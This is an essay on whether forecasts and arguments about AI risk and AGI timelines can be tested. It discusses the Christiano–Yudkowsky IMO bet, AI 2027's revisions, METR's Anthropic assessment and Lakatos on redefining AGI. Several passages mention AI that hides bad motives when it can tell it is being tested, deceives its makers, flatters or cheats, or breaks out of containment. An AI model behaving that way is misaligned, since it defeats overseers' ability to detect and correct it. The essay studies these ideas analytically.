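Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares explain away the friendliness of today's AI. Barnett's group compares that friendliness to a coworker bringing homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or planning to poison everyone, and the cookies are consistent with either motive. We assume generosity unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

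Yudkowsky and Soares treat good and bad behaviour differently. They write that an AI's claims to be friendly are "just not very much evidence about its internal state", but they say their list of misbehaviour looks just like what their theory predicts. This raises the question of whether both claims can be right.

Rapid change and its absence can both count as confirmation. Suppose an AI with alien motives would be friendly in 95 percent of conversations, and one with decent motives in 99 percent. If someone starts out thinking alien motives are 50 percent likely, one friendly conversation lowers that to 49 percent, while one hostile conversation raises it to 83 percent. Hostility is rare on either theory, so it carries more weight when it occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat the two unequally as long as they accept that each friendly conversation makes alien motives slightly less likely.

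Small losses could add up, though. If conversations were independent pieces of evidence, a hundred friendly ones in a row would bring the probability of alien motives below 2 percent, and people have millions every day. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the conversations aren't independent, because the same training shaped the model's behavior in all of them. A million friendly conversations would then be hardly better evidence than a hundred. We would learn more from new situations, especially ones in which the AI could gain something by behaving badly and had no reason to suspect a test.

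S.K., a commenter who answered the essay passage by passage, explains why even those situations might produce no evidence of bad motives. No existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with bad motives would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them. Both points are plausible, but each removes a way in which the theory could be shown to be wrong. A theory can obey the rules of probability and still make almost no predictions that could fail before superintelligence arrives. Barnett and colleagues are largely right about this, and S.K. does not propose a test that could be run sooner.

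Barnett and colleagues argue that everything on the list is "distinctly human" because people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler, whom xAI's chatbot Grok imitated after a change to its instructions, was a real person. S.K. replies that almost no ordinary human would respond to such an instruction by playing Hitler. S.K. also points to GPT-4o's strange fixation on spirals, which some Claude models share, as a drive nobody can readily explain. The list supports neither side until they say in advance what alien behaviour looks like, because one can call nearly any misconduct human and the other can call it alien.

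Some people who worry about AI do say what would reassure them. In a footnote, S.K. quotes AI 2027, a scenario in which AI deceives its makers and, in one ending, destroys humanity. It acknowledges that if the AIs that automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people will find it much easier to notice bad motives, and the story should be more optimistic. Researchers can check whether the AIs reason this way before any catastrophe.

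Others have changed their minds in response to events. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum user describes having doubted, deep down, that AI could cause extinction or a serious loss of control within a few years, until an incident with a "swarm" that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The charge of treating both change and its absence as confirmation doesn't hold here, because the writer was sceptical while things were quiet and became more worried after the incident. To be consistent, the writer should grow slightly less worried with every year that passes without another such incident.

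### Theories that agree until the end

Several commenters on the repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to its demand for data. One wrote that it is silly to object that an argument about AIs that don't exist yet lacks empirical evidence, because one can still examine its logic. Another pointed out that the danger doesn't depend on alien motives, since a person with unlimited power and ordinary selfishness would also be dangerous, and a superintelligent AI whose aims differed from ours in some familiar way could be just as bad. This commenter wanted critics to answer the best version of the argument instead of one book. A third replied, fairly, that readers are entitled to treat the book as its authors' argument, since it is their latest and most careful statement.

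People who demand early tests of a theory face the same demand for their own. Suppose one theory predicts that superintelligent AI will turn on us, another predicts that it will stay friendly, and both predict that weaker AIs will behave well. Good behaviour by weaker AIs then doesn't favour either theory. If this makes the pessimistic theory untestable until superintelligence exists, it makes the optimistic one untestable until then too.

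We trust the colleague's baking because people have eaten a great many office cookies and hardly any were poisoned. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines, so the two sides disagree about which explanation is the ordinary one. Barnett and colleagues therefore can't settle the dispute by saying that we should prefer the ordinary explanation when the evidence is neutral. The lack of a record is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI's preferences will match ours. It is hard to justify that much confidence about a kind of system that nobody has observed.

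Bets might force the two sides to find something they disagree about sooner. In the same discussion, a sceptic of short timelines offered to bet up to $10,000 against them. An opponent answered that money would be worthless to them once AI had either killed everyone or made everyone rich, so the sceptic would have to pay first, perhaps $1,000 in 2026 in exchange for $2,000 plus interest in 2035. The sceptic calculated that, with a 25 percent risk of never getting the money back and an expected return of 7.5 percent a year elsewhere, the repayment would have to be 2.56 times the stake. Such a bet would test beliefs about timing, but it couldn't separate optimists from pessimists, because the sceptic would lose the money in either a catastrophe or a utopia.

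The two sides' predictions about safety fixes may offer a better test. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can try out their methods only on AIs too weak to be dangerous, and that the methods then have to work the first time on a dangerous one. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They note that language models have become far more controllable since GPT-1 because companies kept finding and patching problems. They expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others.

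Every new generation of models is a small version of that step from weaker to stronger. Researchers could take a fix for flattery or cheating that works on one generation, apply it unchanged to the next, and record whether it still works. Yudkowsky and Soares ought to become less confident if fixes keep working through five or six large jumps in ability, while Barnett and colleagues ought to become less confident if fixes keep failing whenever models become much more capable.

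## What dated forecasts predicted and how forecasters revised them

Some people have made dated, numerical forecasts about AGI, and enough of those dates have passed to see how they responded to the results. Forecasters who are open to evidence should write down beforehand what would count as evidence, and move their predicted dates later as well as earlier. They should also sometimes become less confident that AGI will arrive at all, instead of only changing the date.

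### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky and Christiano had very different views of the last years before superintelligence. But in 2021 they struggled to find predictions about the next few years that they disagreed on, because both expected current trends to continue for a while.

Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI. But Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one AI until after the most dangerous period. They disagreed about whether world output would double over four years before the end, but it was hard to see how Yudkowsky could collect if he won. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, suggested paying him once the end looked too close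 for four years of fast growth to come first, for example after a year of 50 percent growth that followed a year of less than 10 percent. He admitted this was unsatisfying.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on forecasting AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which secondary-school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano first guessed that an AI gold medal was well over five years away. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, with exceptions for certain mixes of topics. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance of gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16 percent.

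Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credit instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit", a doubling of his weight relative to Christiano's, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. Since he thought gold was only 8 percent likely, four contests without one should have lowered these probabilities only slightly, to about 23.7 and 28.3 percent.

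### How the bet resolved

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted conditions on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to choose their system before 15 July and could not change it after seeing the problems. The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and partial answers earned no credit. Christiano also noticed that he and Yudkowsky might have predicted different events, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would allow attempts months after the contest. Christiano thought he would have given that version a 10 percent chance.

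On 12 July 2025, traders put the chance of an AI earning a gold-medal score at 45 percent. OpenAI announced such a score a week later, and Google followed two days after that. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved yes. He had correctly expected that solving the hardest problem would be harder for AI than winning a gold medal.

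The bet showed how to make a forecast testable, but it tested very little of what the two men disagreed about. Christiano had warned that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were easy to medium, and that AI could already solve problems like them. The sixth was one of only three since 2000 at the top of a common difficulty scale, so AI's failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. After the market resolved, one reader of Christiano's post admitted losing track of which underlying theories the bet had been about.

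Christiano has since moved much further. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano said AI was on pace for very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. If that happened, it would leave no time for the four-year doubling of output he once expected to come first. His new warning therefore counts against part of his old theory, and the same events can't support both.

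### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, contains dozens of connected predictions, whereas the bet concerned one event. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a *superhuman coder*, which does the work of the company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. It then develops a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can also replace the people who decide what to try, and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year.

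The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the scenario's timeline slightly too fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at publication that his median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Eli Lifland, another author, had a median of 2031 for AGI, by which he meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

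The most likely year for AGI to arrive can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2029. Journalists later compared the year in the title of the scenario *AI 2027* with its forecasters' newer medians, which made the revisions look larger than they were. The forecasters were partly responsible for the confusion because they had put their most likely year in the title. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected the comparison.

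It also means that 2027 could end without AGI and without refuting any of the authors. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes the trade-off behind the scenario. A vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. A detailed story will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how far off it is and in which direction.

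### The model behind the dates

In June 2025 a critic who writes online as titotal published a long attack on the timelines model behind the scenario. The model extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 50 months, so the model predicts tasks of infinite length by a definite date. That date depends on how long a doubling takes now, not on how long the tasks are now, so a forecaster who uses such a curve has already assumed most of the answer. With the same doubling time, AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach infinity on the same day as AI that could manage one-hour tasks.

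The forecasters had also shared a graph whose curve did not match their model, so the forecast's later score depended on which one was used. By early 2026, the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

Lifland's median moved as follows:

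| Date | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | The original model, with allowance for its being wrong |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the group's April model had. The change came mainly from a better account of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than from events in the world. It is good that the group corrected its mistakes in public, even though this made its best-known work look worse. But anyone who had relied on the April dates had relied partly on a modelling error that could be found without any observation of AI.

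Critics who say that believers in short timelines never accept evidence against them have to explain these revisions. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035, which means that his probability of AGI by 2031 fell below one half and he had become less confident that AGI would come early. But we can infer little from his median about how likely he thought it was that AGI would never come.

### The authors grade themselves

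In February 2026 the authors compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the numerical predictions at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
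| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months for the top company | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they did not want to dominate the result. This gave a lower figure than counting each prediction equally, which yields a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of AI to be on pace, but that judgment is harder to check. For example, the scenario described AI agents as "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, which a sympathetic reader could have said of agents in almost any year.

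One of the worst scores was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and that growth since then had been less disappointing. The forecasters could only estimate the speed-up, and they openly revised its starting value after making their prediction. A prediction about something that nobody can measure well is therefore a poor test.

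Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grading to revise the scenario's dates. The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In a July update, they wrote that the pace now looked more like 75 percent. Without the adjustment for slower growth, that would put the takeoff between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

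Authors are not ideal judges of their own forecasts. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* has a page for each prediction that lists evidence on both sides, a status such as "ahead" or "behind", and what would change that status. AI agents collect the evidence, and a person with no connection to the authors approves every status change.

### 2026: earlier again

Forecasters soon began moving their dates earlier instead of later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One could test this by asking the company, although it might not answer honestly.

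Much of the evidence was public. The length of coding tasks that new models could complete had kept growing fast, so Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Others can't check whether that impression justified the cut, and a forecaster can always bring the date closer by lowering the requirement after a good result.

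The authors treated another piece of evidence more carefully. They counted it slightly in favour of early dates that some researchers at AI companies still predicted AI would soon automate AI research. In a footnote they noted that if nobody at the companies had expected automation by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would happen by then. They had thus considered what the opposite observation would mean, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

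In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. They conceded that task length had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts, because it was unclear whether any finite length corresponds to an automated coder. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

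The largest revision came less than three months later. METR spent three months inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR's researchers. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

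In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of an effect this large by November had been under 4 percent. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

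They wrote openly about why their model had been wrong, but it is less clear that they should have trusted METR's estimate so much more than the model. Suppose they had kept the 4 percent, and thought METR would report such a result 80 percent of the time if it was true and 10 percent of the time if it was false. METR's report would then have raised the probability only to 25 percent. To go much higher, they had to think METR very unlikely to be mistaken or have other reasons to distrust the model. They had some other reasons, such as Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI carried out, which also pointed to late 2027 when extrapolated.

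METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't properly check the reasoning behind them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the published version that Anthropic has already passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. It is still unknown whether the acceleration will compound, but Cotra adds that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

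The new forecast could be proved wrong fairly soon. If AI companies are still competing for human researchers at the end of 2027, the forecasters will have been wrong about the superhuman AI researcher, unless the companies have deliberately slowed down. The forecasters rightly stated that exception in advance, but they should also say how large a slowdown would count, because some company will probably have delayed something by then.

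### No AGI on 1 January 2030

Sceptics have made dated forecasts too. In spring 2025, one sceptic predicted in an online post that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that AGI would still not be imminent. The first prediction can be falsified if AGI is defined, but the second is vaguer, because people already disagree about whether AGI is imminent and reaching that date won't settle the disagreement.

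The sceptic gave many reasons, some of which now look weaker. One was that the best models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that ordinary people can solve. The sceptic said in advance that a high score within a few years would show incremental progress towards AGI, that continued low scores would show a lack of progress, and that even a score of 100 percent would not prove that a system was AGI. Another reader replied that scores might jump within a generation or two of models. By the sceptic's own rule, Astra's high scores on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, are evidence of progress and should have made the forecast less certain.

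The sceptic also called progress "slow and incremental", which is hard to maintain after an AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The claim that AI had little clear effect on productivity has held up much better, since economists were still finding only small effects in late 2026. Both results are compatible with the forecast that AGI won't exist in 2030, but the productivity findings support it more.

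The original post also denied that AI was improving on a trend faster than Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. A reader pointed out that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about four times in two years. The sceptic conceded that the comparison was a mistake, because almost anything can outpace Moore's law for a while if it starts low enough, and offered a version without it. The reasoning is fair for short trends, but the new version replaced a claim that the reader could check with one about "general intelligence", for which the sceptic thought hardly any good measures existed.

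The sceptic complained, much as Heaven later did, that belief in a very fast takeoff is consistent with nearly any level of present performance, and that people had held this belief since before ChatGPT. This is a good criticism of anyone who predicts such a takeoff but offers no way to test the prediction before it happens.

Some earlier sceptics named much more dramatic signs. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists, himself included, thought it wildly implausible that an AI would take over the world without warning. They said that people would first see AI agents breaking out of containment and solving Millennium Prize Problems, and that this would be the time to panic. Aaronson holds that both have now happened, and he has changed his mind. He objects to people who deny that AI will do something and then, once it does,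 say that nobody ever denied it and name a new feat to wait for.

These were remembered conversations, not recorded forecasts, so it is hard to know how many people would have accepted the signs at the time. The sceptics Aaronson describes were also partly right, since they expected warnings before any takeover, and warnings have come. The signs support the view that AI is becoming powerful, but they are also evidence that things would not look normal until the end.

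### Patel changes his mind, Erdil mostly doesn't

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that current models learn too poorly on the job to replace most workers. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

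Patel cites METR's assessment, but he also gives weight to AI's progress in mathematics. Two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models that know so many fields don't connect them to make discoveries. Models now do this in mathematics. Patel's question was close to a criterion written down beforehand, since he had identified something AI couldn't do and changed his mind after AI did it.

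The inference from mathematics to AI research is less secure. Toby Ord had objected that AI was starting to automate proofs but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that AI research needs these abilities less, because mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that improve models and can find them by trying a great many ideas. This is plausible for improvements that a quick experiment can confirm, but less so for ideas that show their value only in a very large and expensive training run.

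His other evidence varies in quality. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported that in one summer, its heaviest users among researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day. The OpenAI figure measures how much AI the researchers used, so it doesn't show how much more they discovered.

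Patel had already expected superintelligence eventually, so he changed the date much more than the hypothesis. He also kept part of his old argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he now thinks AI doesn't need to be able to learn like an employee to speed up the research that would give it that ability.

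Ege Erdil, who had accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling unfalsifiable stories, still expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo. He doubts that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, would keep speeding up AI research for long, and gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

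These numbers are closer than the two men's reputations suggest. Suppose an onlooker trusts both equally and takes their probabilities of such an explosion before 2029 as 20 percent for Erdil and 50 percent for Kokotajlo. If it doesn't happen, the onlooker should place about 62 percent of their trust in Erdil's view, since he gave that outcome 80 percent and Kokotajlo gave it 50. If it does happen, Kokotajlo's view should get about 71 percent. Two years of waiting would therefore shift the onlooker's trust without settling which view is right.

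Erdil's median of 2040 is hard to test before then, but he also made predictions for 2027. He expects that by the end of that year, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If it can't, he was too optimistic about the near future, and 2040 may be too early. If it can do these things but little more, he has no reason to choose an earlier date, because he already expected them.

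### What a few revisions can show

The AI Futures Project's record is a clear counterexample to the claim that believers in early AGI never treat disappointing evidence as disappointing, but it doesn't show what most believers do. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their forecasts, explain each change and invite corrections, which makes them easy to study but probably unrepresentative.

The November revisions are also not independent evidence about AI, because the AI Futures Project, Patel and others all relied partly on the same METR assessment. An error in that assessment would affect all of their revisions.

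Mowshowitz argues that many of these forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their progress. He asks what they had expected METR to find. If they expected it to confirm what the companies said, they should have changed their forecasts before it did. They could reasonably reply that outside confirmation is worth more than a company's word, but the question is still a good test of any sudden revision. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, and worries that some people have now revised their forecasts too far.

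Judging a whole community requires forecasts from many of its members, including those who are never interviewed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that comes closer to providing them. Respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Because they overestimated one measure and underestimated the other, a general belief that everything would go faster probably doesn't explain their errors.

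The survey's questions all resolve within a year, so the answers reveal little about whether respondents would ever give up on AGI. A better version would ask the same randomly chosen people every year for their probability of AGI by several dates and their probability that it never comes, and would record beforehand which results ought to lower each number. Individuals can do part of this themselves. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas, such as mathematics and video production. It gives AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of managing each harder one. If those probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The forecasts were too cautious if AI manages all ten tasks, and far too hopeful if it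 manages none.

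## Whether changing a definition makes a theory untestable

Changing the definition of AGI can make a failed forecast come true without changing its date, whereas postponing the date leaves a record that others can check. Popper wanted people to fix their criteria beforehand, but later changes aren't always cheating. Scientists often redefine their terms, sometimes right after an embarrassing result, and some of those changes were great discoveries. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to work out how to tell the good changes from the bad.

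### A planet, a cloud and an element

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, observed that scientists rarely drop a theory because one observation contradicts it. They work within what he called a research programme, which has a *hard core* of a few assumptions they have decided not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. The programme also has a *protective belt* of other assumptions, such as how many planets there are or how telescopes work, which scientists change when a prediction fails.

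Lakatos imagined a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. Newtonian astronomers suggest that an unknown small planet is pulling on it, calculate where that planet must be, and build a bigger telescope to look. If they don't find it, they suggest that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and send a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing, they may question its instruments.

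Lakatos approved of this, although it sounds like the behaviour Popper complained about, because each excuse committed the astronomers to something new they could look for. He called a series of theories *progressive* if each version rules out more than the last and at least some of the new predictions come true. Otherwise the series is *degenerating*. One way to degenerate is to reinterpret words so that the theory rules out less than before. Lakatos wrote that this removes the contradiction "in a merely semantical, unscientific way".

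Changing the meaning of a word can also be progressive. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, counting hydrogen as 1, but chlorine's was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and looked for better ways to purify them, assuming that chemical reactions could separate any two elements. In the early twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that assumption and changed the meaning of "pure element". Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, now called isotopes, which behave alike in chemical reactions but weigh about 35 and 37. About three in four are the lighter kind, so the average weight is about (3 × 35 + 37) / 4, or 35.5.

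The new definition used by Rutherford's school implied that a physical method, such as a powerful centrifuge, could split chlorine into parts with nearly whole-number weights. This implication could be tested, even though one could accuse the school of changing the definition to save Prout's hypothesis. If every attempt to split chlorine this way had failed, the change would have looked like an excuse.

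In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave Marxism as an example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. When neither happened, they defended the theory with explanations "cooked up after the event", which led to no surprising prediction that came true. Lakatos didn't think people had to abandon a degenerating programme at once, since a programme may need decades to produce results. He saw nothing dishonest in sticking with one that is doing badly, as long as its record stays public.

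A definition of AGI makes no predictions by itself, so Lakatos's test applies only to claims that use such a definition. Applying the test requires writing down what a claim ruled out before the definition changed, what it rules out now, and whether any of its new predictions have come true.

### Is the disorder a symptom?

Many people find the confusion over AGI's definition suspicious. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) described the definitions as "all over the map". In early 2026, Longmire, an independent researcher, argued that the confusion is a symptom of a degenerating research programme in Lakatos's sense.

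Longmire bases the argument on how the definition has changed. In Longmire's account, AGI before 2020 meant human-level intelligence across cognitive domains, and the Turing test was the benchmark. Then language models passed informal versions of the test while still reasoning badly, and DeepMind's researchers proposed their levels of AGI. Longmire accepts this change as legitimate because it led to measurable predictions. In 2024, when most companies' AI projects were failing, OpenAI redefined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) then declared in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that existing systems qualify. Longmire concludes that people responded to each failure by shrinking the definition instead of predicting something new.

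The dates don't fit the claim that AGI was redefined to excuse failures. OpenAI published its economic definition in 2018, six years before the failures in question. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* said in October 2023 that generality "has already been achieved". Not everyone started from the Turing test, either. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected in 1970 that machines would "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, quotes a definition by Pennachin and Goertzel that requires a program to have its own "thoughts, worries, feelings".

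Some of the changes also made AGI harder to claim. Longmire lists the second version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles as a response to failure, but top scores fell from 85 percent on the first version to about 1 percent on the second. Chollet had argued for years that high scores can come from training rather than intelligence, so he was unlikely to be protecting a forecast that AGI was near.

It is also doubtful that these definitions form a single programme. In Longmire's history, DeepMind researchers, OpenAI, a test designer, a group of academics and an investment firm each define AGI. They may all believe that machines can be generally intelligent, but OpenAI did not write the definition in its charter to repair DeepMind's. Longmire also quotes Dario Amodei's remark that AGI is "a marketing term", which rejects the word instead of redefining it.

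A better candidate for a programme is the narrower view that training larger language models for longer will keep producing more general abilities. Longmire grants that this approach produced real surprises, such as models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Longmire also said that AI agents working alone for long periods on genuinely new tasks would revive it, and gave a 20 to 25 percent chance that agents would produce a real surprise within two years. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 look much like that surprise.

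Longmire's own theory is that current AI can only transform what it has learned, and that general intelligence requires something more. Longmire lists five predictions from the theory and marks them all as confirmed. But the confirming studies were already out when the list appeared, and Longmire doesn't show that the predictions came first, so they count for little by Lakatos's standard. One prediction, that AI would plateau on deliberately unfamiliar tasks, relied on the 1 percent score and has held up poorly. To Longmire's credit, the essay also lists three results that would weaken the theory and gives a probability for each.

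Longmire's description fits some cases. In August 2025 CNBC asked Altman whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI. Newsio (2025) reports that he called AGI "not a super useful term" and said that what matters is the continuing exponential growth in what models can do. He had earlier expected AGI fairly soon. His reason for doubting the term was sound, since a definition based on the world's work changes as the work does. But he was asked about a milestone and answered with a claim about growth, without saying how to measure it. Longmire's description is also harder to dismiss because the field gradually dropped physical tasks from the definition, and progress on those tasks was slow.

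### The road to the Bay Area

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered a more innocent explanation. He compared reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area. Everyone in the car knows where they are going when they are far away, but they may disagree about whether they have arrived because the region has no sharp edge. Whether Vacaville counts as the Bay Area doesn't matter to anyone leaving Chicago, but once the car gets there, it matters a lot to a passenger who was promised lunch on arrival.

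Toner had made a similar point earlier in the year, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept. When each AI system could do only one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam, progress towards one definition of AGI was also progress towards the others. AI is now very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system may meet one definition years before it meets another. Toner notes that serious people had claimed AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it a decade or more away.

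If Irving and Toner are right, the definitions always differed, and people could start arguing without anyone changing theirs. The variety of early definitions supports this, as does the fact that journalists were still quoting OpenAI's charter wording in 2026. But the early variety doesn't rule out that some people also changed their definitions to escape a failure.

Researchers could test this by following individuals over time. If Longmire is right, people who made predictions about AGI should tend to loosen their definitions soon after those predictions fail, and do so more often than people who made no predictions. If vagueness explains the disorder, most people should keep the definition they started with, and those who change it should tighten it about as often as they loosen it. Researchers could collect dated definitions from a few hundred writers, remove the names and dates, and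 ask judges which of each writer's definitions is harder to meet.

In Irving's comparison, people disagree about where the Bay Area ends, but nobody doubts that the middle of San Francisco is in it. This also suggests that the dispute over AGI should die down once AI can do everything the serious definitions require, including the physical work. If people still argued just as much, vague boundaries would not explain why.

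The comparison excuses a blurred definition of AGI only for people who expect AI to improve by degrees. People who promised a sudden upheaval predicted an abrupt change, which should have a clear boundary.

### What sceptics said before and after

Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Longmire thinks the sceptics have a better record than the believers, but agrees that the sceptics' position becomes unfalsifiable if they call every new ability "not real intelligence" without saying what would count as real intelligence. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what particular sceptics said before and after AI gained the ability in question.

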